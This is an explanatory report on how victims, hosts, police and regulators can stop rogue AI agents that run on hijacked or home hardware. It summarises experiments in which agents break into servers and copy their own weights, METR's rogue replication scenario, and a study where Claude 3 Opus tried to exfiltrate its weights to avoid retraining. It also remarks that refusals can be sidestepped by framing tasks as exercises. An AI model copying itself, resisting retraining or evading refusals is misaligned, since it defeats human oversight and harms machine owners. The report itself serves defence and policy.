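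Strangers find these servers quickly. Rapid7 saw signs of outside access, such as models loaded from a bare numerical address, on 4,209 of its 7,675 servers (54.8%). *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that received their first malicious request within five hours and logged 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over four weeks. Only about 6% of those addresses (some 680) sent a request for a model to generate anything, and most requests just checked what was available. Few of the visitors were therefore running an agent on the decoys, and a sign of outside access on a real server doesn't show that anyone has run one there.

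### What the owner can see and stop

The owner of an open model server can refuse the agent's requests, as an inference company can. An owner who records the requests can also learn about the agent, because each one contains its full instructions, conversation and list of tools, according to Zenity Labs. The instructions may name the agent's target, which would let the owner warn the victim. The requests also come from a network address that may be one step closer to the operator. In the Sysdig case, the addresses belonged to home and small-business internet providers in India, and those providers could match the addresses to customers. One operator Zenity caught had accidentally included a GitHub username in the requests, which led to an anonymous account that was probably the operator's.

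Few owners will notice any of this on their own. Clark observes that an owner who has left a server exposed is by definition not watching it, and will see at most a busy processor and an open port. The victim's logs don't show the model server's address, so the owner is more likely to hear from a security company that scans for open servers, or from the harness's cloud host, than from the victim.

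Once warned, the owner can block outside access to the server in minutes by changing a setting and restarting it. This stops the agent only until its operator connects it to another of the thousands of open servers, and any mining software the agent has already installed keeps running.

If an agent is running on a hijacked computer, the owner should disconnect the computer from the network, save a copy of the disk as evidence, reinstall the system, and change every password the agent could have read. They also need to fix the weakness that let the agent in, or it can return the same way. If the computer is rented, its host can suspend it until the owner can clean it.

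### Two laboratory tests of agents that copy themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods, so people can stop them by fixing the few flaws those methods use. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an open model to work out a different approach for each machine. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it took over 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4:

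23.1 ÷ 33 = 70.0% taken over

20.4 ÷ 33 = 61.8% copied to

Guan and colleagues give the first share as 73.8%, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified.

The worm used an unaltered open model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. Copies on the other machines were designed to send their text to a copy with a GPU, though in the main experiment a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for all of them. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

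Every machine on the network had at least one planted weakness and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus or intrusion detection software. Even so, only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The worm did well overall because its copies kept retrying machines after failed attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show how it would perform on a network where weak machines are rare and defenders are watching.

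They also write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm because the surviving copies would carry on, but this is true only if those copies can still reach a model. Responders could leave the remaining copies unable to plan by shutting down every GPU machine the worm was using, or by cutting the other copies off from those machines. Guan and colleagues point out that a more advanced worm could use stolen keys to switch to hosted models. A model company could then revoke the keys.

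*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, run for the research group Palisade. The researchers told an agent to break into a server, copy its own weights and harness there, and start a working model. The table gives the results for four open models on the first target. Several models often refused the task, so the success rate depends on whether refusals are counted.

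| Open model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

An operator could avoid many of the refusals by describing the task as an exercise or by using a model with its refusals removed, so the higher percentages are probably the better guide.

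Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and gave it a single prompt. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The machines came from three cloud providers, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers stopped the experiment there, with the last copy ready to continue. One successful chain shows that this kind of repeated copying is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

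These targets were even easier than those in Guan and colleagues' test. Each server had one simple weakness, no defences, a GPU large enough for the model, and a login for the whole machine stored where the agent could find it. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues expect that, outside the laboratory, an agent's main difficulty would be finding suitable GPU servers that it can reach and break into.

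In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring its own copy. Hugging Face could have blocked that route by removing the model, but the agent would still have had its own copy.

Newer models will probably do better. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed the task in 6% of runs in which it didn't refuse, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, completed it in 81%. Both are closed models and were copying an open model's weights, not their own. Open models will probably reach similar rates, though the largest would need far more hardware for each copy.

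### Removing copies faster than they appear

Suppose each copy makes new ones at an average rate of *a* per day, and responders remove each copy at an average rate of *b* per day. If there are *N* copies at the start, the expected number after *t* days is:

N × e^((a − b)t)

If *a* is larger than *b*, the expected number grows. The agent is certain to die out only if *b* is at least as large as *a*. When the two are equal, the expected number stays the same, but random changes eventually bring the actual number to zero, which may take a very long time.

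The table starts with 100 copies and assumes that each makes a new one every two days on average, so *a* is 0.5. In the last row, responders are quick but always miss one in ten copies, both original and new.

| Removal rate per day (*b*) | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 201 | 406 | 1,644 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 3 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
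| 1.0, but one copy in ten is never found | 51 | 91 | 302 |

In the last row, the number falls to about 46 on the fourth day and then starts to rise. The copies that nobody finds keep making new ones, and nobody finds a tenth of those either. Even if responders removed all the others instantly, the hidden copies would multiply at a rate of:

0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per day

The copies would then double in number about every 14 days. Responders who count only the copies they can see could easily think they had won in the first week. A single sweep that removed 95 of 100 copies could also look like a success, but without follow-up the other five could grow back to 100 in six days.

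Acting early makes a large difference because a small group of copies may die out by chance. When *a* is larger than *b*, the probability that N copies and all their descendants die out is (b ÷ a)^N. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, this probability is 80% for a single copy but 11% for ten.

Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to spread from one machine to half the network, an average rate of about 0.56 per day, which is close to 0.5. To match a rate of 0.5 per day, responders would have to remove half of all copies within 1.4 days of appearing. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations just to detect an intrusion.

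The formula is too pessimistic in assuming an endless supply of weak machines. At 0.56 per day, the worm would have had about 50 copies after a week, more than the 33 machines on the network. It actually had about 20, because the remaining machines were harder to break into. Patching machines lowers *a* in the same way. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3, the agent spreads, but if owners patch half of the weak machines, *a* falls to roughly 0.25, below *b*, and the agent dies out.

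### METR's rogue replication scenario

Much of the concern about self-copying agents goes back to *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It describes a scenario in which agents earn money, spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves, and repeat this until the authorities can no longer shut them all down.

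METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that agents which captured 5% of the market for one kind of fraud, in which criminals impersonate a company's executives or suppliers by email, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might get past identity checks with shell companies, or buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the computing power available for running models. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for renting an A100, the data-centre GPU that ran their smaller models. At $2 an hour, an income of $200 million would pay for:

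$200 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 11,400 GPUs running all year

That is an upper limit, since the agents would have other costs and would lose some accounts and machines. METR's authors disagreed about how much the scenario mattered by itself. Agents able to do all this could do many other dangerous things, so testing for general autonomy might be enough.

Since then, small open models have become able to copy themselves onto weakly protected machines. METR's agents mostly had to buy computing power, so companies could refuse to sell it to them. The agents in the 2026 experiments instead took it from machines they had broken into. Agents that steal computing power may be easier to notice, however, because the owner of each hijacked machine has a reason to act.

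The evidence that agents would copy themselves without being told to is weaker. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in success on replication tests from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and it then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials. The more immediate danger seems to be that a person starts a self-copying agent and then loses control of it or doesn't care what it does. The operators in the Symantec, Sysdig and Zenity cases had all chosen to run attack tools.

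Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped replication in 2026 from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards under its safety policy, and that OpenAI moved it in its own policy to a research category that doesn't delay a release. These policies never applied to the developers of the open models in the tests.

### Closing servers, warning owners and patching

Closing exposed model servers is the easiest remedy, because it takes computing power away from every operator who uses them. Clark and Zenity Labs advise owners to accept connections only from their own network and to require a proper login. Software makers can help by choosing safer default settings, which would also protect owners who never read a warning. LiteLLM, a program that gives users a single interface to many models, accepts connections from anywhere by default and checks for a key only if the owner has set one.

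Somebody has to tell the owners of servers that are already exposed. The Shadowserver Foundation is a non-profit that sends free reports to the people responsible for a network. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for publicly exposed copies of 15 programs that let agents carry out attacks. A report about one of these programs might help a hosting company find a customer who is running attacks, or help an owner find a machine that a stranger has taken over.

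Warnings work slowly. In Vasek and Moore's experiment with hacked websites, 62% of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean after 16 days, an average removal rate of about 0.06 per day. That rate is useful against open model servers, which don't multiply by themselves, but far too slow against an agent that makes a new copy every two days.

Patching helps less against an adaptive worm than against an ordinary one, because an adaptive worm can look for another way in. It can also exploit newly published flaws. Guan and colleagues set up three extra machines with vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended, and gave the worm access to published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Owners therefore have less time to install a patch once a flaw is public. Still, the worm took days to do what some earlier worms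 did in minutes, so a fast security team could outpace it.

Isolation slows the spread even when some flaws remain. An organisation can divide its network so that a hijacked office computer can't connect to the machines that hold GPUs or backups. Isolation also applies to worms made of text, which spread when one agent persuades another to adopt and pass on its instructions. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested one against OpenClaw agents, and the worm's attacks succeeded 63% of the time. Turning on OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach, stopped the worm completely, but few of the real configurations examined had it enabled.

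A modest reduction in spread can be enough to end an outbreak, because the outbreak shrinks once each infected agent infects, on average, fewer than one other before somebody cleans it. That average is *a* ÷ *b* in the formula above. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through an invented example with two kinds of agent. Neither kind could sustain the spread alone, but because they also infect each other, the average is 1.092. Isolating the agents and controlling what they store between sessions reduces it to 0.381. After five rounds, 100 infected agents would become about 155 without these measures and fewer than one with them.

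Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could retake cleaned machines and share stolen passwords. An organisation that cleans one machine at a time while the others stay connected may therefore have to clean the same ones again. It would do better to disconnect the whole affected part of the network first, then reinstall, patch and change passwords before reconnecting anything.

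### Cleaning machines under a court order

If owners don't respond, the police may be able to clean their machines remotely. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program used by hackers it linked to the Chinese government, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI acted under nine court warrants, the first of which it obtained in August 2024. Many owners didn't know their computers were infected, and the FBI informed them through their internet providers.

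The operation was possible because PlugX had a command to delete itself and regularly contacted a server whose address was built into the program. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained control of that address. The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't affect anything else on the computers, then had it sent to the infected machines in the United States.

An agent that relies on one control server could be vulnerable to the same method, whatever model it uses. But Guan and colleagues' worm has no such server, and an agent's creator need not include a delete command. Investigators would then have to break into each machine, perhaps through the hole the agent had used, and remove software that may differ from one machine to the next. This is much more likely to damage something, and a judge might reasonably refuse to allow it. It would still be more controlled than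 Vermeer's idea of fighting a rogue AI with self-spreading programs.

A warrant might also be harder to get for a model server that its owner has merely left open. The federal rule that lets one judge authorise searches of hacked computers across many districts applies to computers that have been "damaged without authorization". A stranger who only sends prompts to a server may not have damaged it. Acting on machines abroad requires the cooperation of their governments, as it did in the PlugX case. Even if the agent is deleted from its victims' computers, the operator still has the original copy and can release it again.

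## Agents on the operator's own hardware

The owner of a hijacked computer usually wants the agent gone, but when the operator owns the computer, only the person who started the agent can switch it off at will. No hosting company can suspend the machine, no model company can close an account, and there is no server rent that could go unpaid. Other people can refuse to deal with the agent or plant text that may lead its model to stop, but they need access to the machine to be sure of ending the process.

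### What the agent still needs from others

| What the agent uses | Who supplies it | Can the agent do without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, inference program and harness | Their developers | Yes, once the operator has downloaded them |
| Electricity | A power company | Only with a generator or solar panels |
| Internet connection | An access provider | For some of its work, and a mobile phone can replace the provider |
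| Accounts | Mail providers, social networks and other sites | Not if it deals with people there |
| Payments | Banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Yes, unless it buys services or collects money |

This dependence helps victims more with some harms than with others. An agent that harasses somebody needs a working account every day, so a platform can interrupt it repeatedly. But an agent that searches published source code for security flaws needs to download the code only once. It can then work offline for weeks and contact a victim only when it has a working attack. Until then, platforms and victims have almost nothing to detect.

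### How capable a model at home can be

The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka measures this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the open model's score on the Progress Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind on 3 December. AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

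Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months in early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from a previous six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

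Published test scores probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how well an agent would do real work.

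All these figures cover open models of any size, and the leading ones are far too large for a gaming computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit on a single high-end gaming card lag behind the best closed models. The lag ranged from 6.3 months on one combined index to 12.4 months on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. If it still held in December 2026, a home operator could run models roughly as capable as the best closed models from between December 2025 and June 2026.

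That probably overstates what the operator has. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. It also assumed that the model handled only about 8,000 tokens of text at a time, which allowed up to 40 billion parameters on NVIDIA's RTX 5090. Agents often need more, because the harness keeps adding results to the text. At 20,000 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the working memory rises from about 6 to 15 gibibytes (GiB). With 2 GiB of other overhead, the limit becomes:

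(29.8 − 15 − 2) GiB ÷ 0.54 bytes per parameter ≈ 25 billion parameters

Newer models often use working memory more efficiently, so the true limit may be higher. The lag may also be shrinking. In the voting test, models that fit on one card were gaining 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best closed models.

A wealthier operator can buy several cards or a computer with more memory. In 2025, Apple began selling a desktop with up to 512 GB of memory, enough to run a 4-bit version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, though slowly.

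### What harm one computer can do

A model of this size can hold a conversation, research a person and write convincing abusive or fraudulent messages. It can also break into neglected machines, as Qwen3.6-27B did in the self-copying tests.

Attacks on well-maintained software still mostly require larger models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is almost certainly too large for a gaming graphics card, but if past trends hold, a model that fits on one could do the same within a year or so.

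One card can also produce a lot of text. To generate a token, a conventional model has to read all its weights from the card's memory, and an RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second. For a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, that gives at most:

1,000 GB per second ÷ 13.5 GB ≈ 74 tokens a second

74 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.4 million tokens a day

An agent that used 2,000 tokens to plan and write each message could produce about 3,200 messages a day. Reading replies would slow it down, but the inference server can work on several conversations at once, which raises the total. A scam will therefore usually reach the limits on new accounts before it reaches the limits of the graphics card.

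The card would take much longer on a long technical task, such as searching a large program for flaws. If the search took 300 million tokens, the card would need about 47 days. An operator with a hundred such cards could finish in half a day if the work could be split evenly among them.

### Finding the house

Police can usually trace the agent's logins on a platform to an internet provider. In the United States, they can then subpoena the provider for the customer's name and street address without a judge's approval. Many providers put several customers behind one IP address, so the provider may also need the connection's port number to identify the right customer, and platforms don't always record it.

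Tracing an internet connection identifies the person who pays for it, who may not be the operator. The subscriber could be a parent, a landlord or someone whose router relays strangers' traffic. In 2011, federal agents raided a home in Buffalo, New York, over child abuse images that a neighbour had downloaded through the owner's open wifi.

American police need a warrant from a judge to search the operator's home. They have to show probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is there, and describe what they want to take. Running an open model, even one with its refusals removed, isn't a crime in itself, so the warrant application has to rest on what the agent did to somebody. The victim's saved messages and the platform's login records are therefore much more useful than proof of which model the agent used.

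A case in Wisconsin shows how police can reach someone who uses an open model privately. In May 2024, federal authorities arrested a man accused of making sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion, an open image model. He came to their attention after Instagram, where he had allegedly sent images to somebody, reported his account to the national clearing house for such reports. Investigators recovered images and prompts from his laptop. He was not using an agent, but the same route would work against many agents. A judge later dismissed a charge of possessing the images at home, on constitutional grounds, but kept the charges of producing and distributing them.

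### Seizing the machine

Officers can stop the agent by unplugging the computer, but if the operator has encrypted the disk, the files may be readable only while the computer is on. Specialists therefore prefer to disconnect it from the network and copy everything before they switch it off. For the same reason, when the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, in a public library in 2013, agents waited until his laptop was open.

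After a seizure, an operator with a backup can restart the agent on another computer unless a court detains them or restricts their use of computers. But no other measure, including suspending an account or freezing a wallet, can take away the machine and identify the operator at the same time.

It is also slow, because the police have to obtain records from at least two companies, work out who lives at the address and persuade a judge before they reach the door. They may manage this in days if lives are at risk, but a victim of harassment or a small fraud may wait months or find that nobody takes the case.

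If the operator is abroad, police need help from the authorities there. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. Countries in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime can save evidence faster, because they run 24-hour contact points and can have data preserved for at least 60 days while a formal request goes through. None of this helps much if the other government won't cooperate. Russia's constitution, for example, forbids extraditing Russian citizens. Prosecutors can still charge the operator, which makes foreign travel risky but doesn't stop the machine.

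An unattended machine is easier to stop if people can physically get to it. Police with a warrant can enter when nobody is home, and a relative or housemate can unplug the computer. A power cut may also stop the agent, because a desktop restarts only if somebody has set it to, and the harness resumes only if it launches automatically. If the disk needs a password at startup, the agent stays off until a person types it. Encrypting the disk this way to frustrate the police therefore also makes the agent less likely to keep running once the operator is gone.

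### Controls in the chip

Because police can't reach every machine, some researchers and legislators want controls built into chips. Most of their proposals aim to stop chip smuggling or enforce limits on training powerful models, so they don't cover the hardware a home operator is most likely to have.

| Control | Chips it covers | Gaming cards | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act, as drafted in June 2026 | Exported data-centre AI chips | Excluded | Mostly excluded, unless somebody moves or transfers them abroad |
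| Licences that the chip must renew | Mainly new data-centre chips | Usually excluded, though technically possible | Only if new firmware can add the check and the owner installs it |
| Chips that enforce rules themselves | New chips with special security hardware | Usually excluded | Excluded |

**Location checks.** The most precise version works by timing a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds limits the distance to:

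10 ÷ 2 × 200 km = 1,000 km

Chip location verification can help show that a chip isn't in China, but it can't identify which house a chip is in. A regulator therefore couldn't use it to find an agent or stop one.

The Chip Security Act wouldn't always require even this. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version for the annual defence bill that would also allow site inspections or a trusted company's statement that it still has its chips. It excludes chips in the United States and those that manufacturers don't design or market for data centres. It also doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch" or anything else that might hinder a chip's operation.

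Congress had not passed the Act by 5 December 2026. A House committee approved a separate bill by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), but neither chamber had voted on it. In July, lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) called his backing the last approval needed and expected the full package within days. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the Act will probably become law in some form, though the final text may differ from the June draft.

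Critics disagree about whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timed checks backed by inspections were affordable and would produce leads on smugglers, but warned that the checks' shortcomings had received too little attention.

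The June draft would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants to make this record compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty. The record would be a form of surveillance for companies that rent out chips or do confidential research, and it would be valuable to a thief or a hostile government. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that improved checks might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

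**Remote licences.** A licensing scheme could go further and stop a chip from working. The chip would hold the licensing authority's public key and a counter that limits how long the chip can run. Before the counter reached zero, the owner would have to load a new licence signed by the authority, or the chip would slow down or stop. Researchers at the think tank CNAS proposed controls of this kind for data-centre chips in 2024.

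The authority would still have to know which chip the agent was using before it could withhold a licence. The licensing system could also be attacked or abused. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone, and someone who disrupted renewals could shut down hospitals and research laboratories. A government could refuse licences to its critics. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. The security objection holds even though NVIDIA has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules.

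In 2021, NVIDIA sold the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limit that roughly halved its speed when it detected Ethereum mining. The limit didn't apply to cards NVIDIA had already sold. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver that removed it, and by 2022 mining software could get around the limit on most of the affected cards. A harmful conversation would also be harder for a card to detect than Ethereum mining, which is a repetitive calculation and fairly easy to recognise.

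**Chips that enforce rules.** A more ambitious proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, puts a secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor checks each job against a set of rules and blocks any job that breaks them. No outside server has to approve the job, so the chip can enforce limits without reporting what its owner is doing. The proposal's designers favour letting outsiders inspect the design, partly to address fears of hidden surveillance.

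Such a processor could check how many chips are working together or how much training they have done. It would struggle to recognise a harmful agent, for the same reason a GPU host does. A stricter rule could allow only weights signed by an approved company. That would block models with their refusals removed, but it would also prevent people from training their own and let whoever approved the signatures veto what everyone else could run.

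Even a worldwide rule for new gaming cards would take years to matter. NVIDIA's RTX 3090, which came out in 2020, has the 24 GB of memory that a 27-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bits. Operators could keep using old cards until they failed, and buy more second-hand.

### Are local agents beyond remedy?

Nobody can recall released weights, and new chip rules would not affect chips people already own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2026 that releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of such releases, argues that attackers also adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

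Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built against one attack can stop millions more. His company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Local agents also have to reach other people to do most kinds of harm, and platforms can block the messages and logins they use, while police can trace them.

The optimists are more convincing about harm that requires repeated contact with targets, such as harassment and fraud, and the pessimists about harm that requires only one contact. A scam agent needs working accounts and a way to collect money, so platforms and payment firms can make it unprofitable even if it runs for years. But if an agent has spent six weeks offline preparing an attack, blocking its address afterwards achieves little, and its targets depend on having already fixed the flaw it exploits.

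AISI argues that the gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed came in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag of 6 to 12 months reported by Epoch AI applies to hacking, open models that run on gaming cards will reach similar ability between October 2026 and April 2027, so much of the time to prepare may already have passed.

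A single card also limits how much the agent can do. It can write to thousands of people, but it can't run a large model or many demanding tasks at once. An operator who wants more has to buy more hardware, rent it or steal it. Buying keeps the hardware under the operator's control, but it costs money and leaves more for the police to find. If the operator rents or steals hardware instead, its host or owner can switch the agent off.

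## Where to report, and who can order others to act

Victims can rarely disable an agent's machine, account or wallet themselves, so they have to persuade someone who can, or find an authority with the power to order it. Reporting is free and quick, but most organisations that accept reports can only act on their own service or pass the information on. Courts and police can compel others to act, but they usually take much longer.

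### Five places to send a report

| Where to report | Evidence to send | Must it respond? | Can it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's abuse desk | Account or network address, exact time, logs or complete messages | In the EU, often; in the US, usually not | Yes, but only on its own service |
| National computer emergency team | Technical logs and a list of affected systems | Only to some organisations | No, but it can warn others and ask providers to act |
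| Cybercrime police | Messages, logs, payment details and losses | They rarely have to investigate | Yes, by seizing the machine |
| The victim's bank, which reports financial crime | Date, amount and recipient of the payment | It must report suspected crime to the authorities | No, but it may be able to stop a payment |
| AI incident database | An account of what happened | No | No |

Only an incident database requires the harm to involve AI.

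An abuse desk is usually the fastest place to report an agent because it can act on its own service without anyone's permission. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its customers must accept notices of illegal content, confirm receipt and tell the sender what it decided. The notice should give the content's exact location and explain why it is illegal. A company that fails to act on a notice that makes the illegality clear can lose its protection from liability. These rules suit a complaint about stolen files on a website better than one about attacks from a rented machine. American companies have no general duty to answer notices, and federal law protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post.

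National computer emergency teams, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, help victims recover and warn other likely targets. CISA can subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable system in critical infrastructure, but only to warn the owner. It can't order a private host to disconnect a customer. EU law requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to report significant incidents, and the national team should reply within 24 hours if possible. A private person who reports a threatening email has no right to a reply under these rules.

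Police can do the most but take up few cases. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024. Its team that asks banks to stop recent transfers worked on only about 3,000 cases that year, freezing $562 million (66%) of the roughly $848 million it tried to stop. A complaint is still worth filing even if no detective reads it soon, because it may link the agent to other victims, and exchanges and stablecoin issuers respond more readily to police than to strangers.

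American banks generally have 30 days to report a suspicious payment to the authorities, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. The report is confidential and doesn't freeze any money. In Britain, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make a payment. The bank then has to hold the money for up to seven working days while the agency decides, and for another 31 days if the agency refuses.

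Several civil society groups keep public databases of AI incidents. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that no such system yet committed a government or company to respond. An entry may help researchers notice a pattern, but a victim who needs help quickly should make all other reports first.

### Suing somebody whose name nobody knows

A court can act before anyone has identified the wrongdoer. In the United States, the victim sues "John Doe", and the case usually has four steps:

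1. The victim files a complaint that describes the defendant by what they used, such as an email account, a web address or a wallet.
2. The victim asks for early disclosure. The two sides normally have to confer before either can demand records, which is impossible if one of them is unknown. A judge can waive this and let the victim subpoena hosts, platforms and internet providers for the subscriber's details.
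3. The victim asks for an injunction. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without warning the defendant, usually for up to 14 days. An anonymous operator may ignore it, so the victim also asks the court to direct intermediaries, such as a domain registry, to act.
4. If the records reveal a name, the victim replaces "John Doe" with it.

English courts allow similar claims against "persons unknown". In 2019, a court froze bitcoin that unidentified hackers had received as a ransom, after investigators traced it to the exchange Bitfinex.

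Microsoft used the American process against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' login credentials that were exposed online, used them to get into AI services and resold the access. The buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

| Date | Event | Time since discovery |
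|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Microsoft discovers the abuse | – |
| December 2024 | Microsoft sues ten unnamed defendants in Virginia, and the court lets it seize a website | About 5 months |
| January 2025 | The court unseals the case | About 6 months |
| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft files a complaint naming four people | About 7 months |

The July date comes from teiss, a cybersecurity news site. Microsoft filed the case under seal, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, so the defendants had no public notice of it. The restraining order took the website away from the group. It also let Microsoft redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators, CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports. Microsoft also secured early disclosure and the preservation of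 evidence at the group's hosts.

When the case became public, members of the group began blaming each other, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. The four people Microsoft named appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) argued that a Virginia court could still hear the case because the group had used an Amazon server in the state and .org and .net web addresses, whose registries are both in Reston, Virginia. A plaintiff would have fewer such links to rely on if an agent had no domain and no American host.

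Storm-2139's members were abusing a hosted service, so Microsoft could also cut off the stolen credentials. A victim of a self-hosted agent could use the same kind of lawsuit to seize the agent's website or identify its operator, but not to cut off its access to the model. The victim would also need money and patience, since even Microsoft, which has its own Digital Crimes Unit, took seven months to name anybody. Group members also published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, a risk that a private person might be unwilling to take.

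Suing can also warn the operator, because a cable company that receives a court order for a customer's name in a civil case must tell the customer. If the agent has only published insults or accusations, many American courts want evidence of a real legal claim before they unmask the author, because otherwise companies could use lawsuits to expose anonymous critics. Even winning may not get the text removed. In 2018, California's Supreme Court ruled that a lawyer who had won a defamation case against a reviewer couldn't use the judgment to make Yelp delete the reviews.

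Microsoft routinely files such suits. In another, against Does 1 to 5, it obtained a restraining order and sought an injunction directing domain registries and registrars to act. It warned the defendants in its notice that the court could rule against them by default if they didn't respond. An absent operator can't block a case by staying silent, but a default judgment is only useful if somebody other than the operator can carry it out.

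### Shutdown plans that need a company in control

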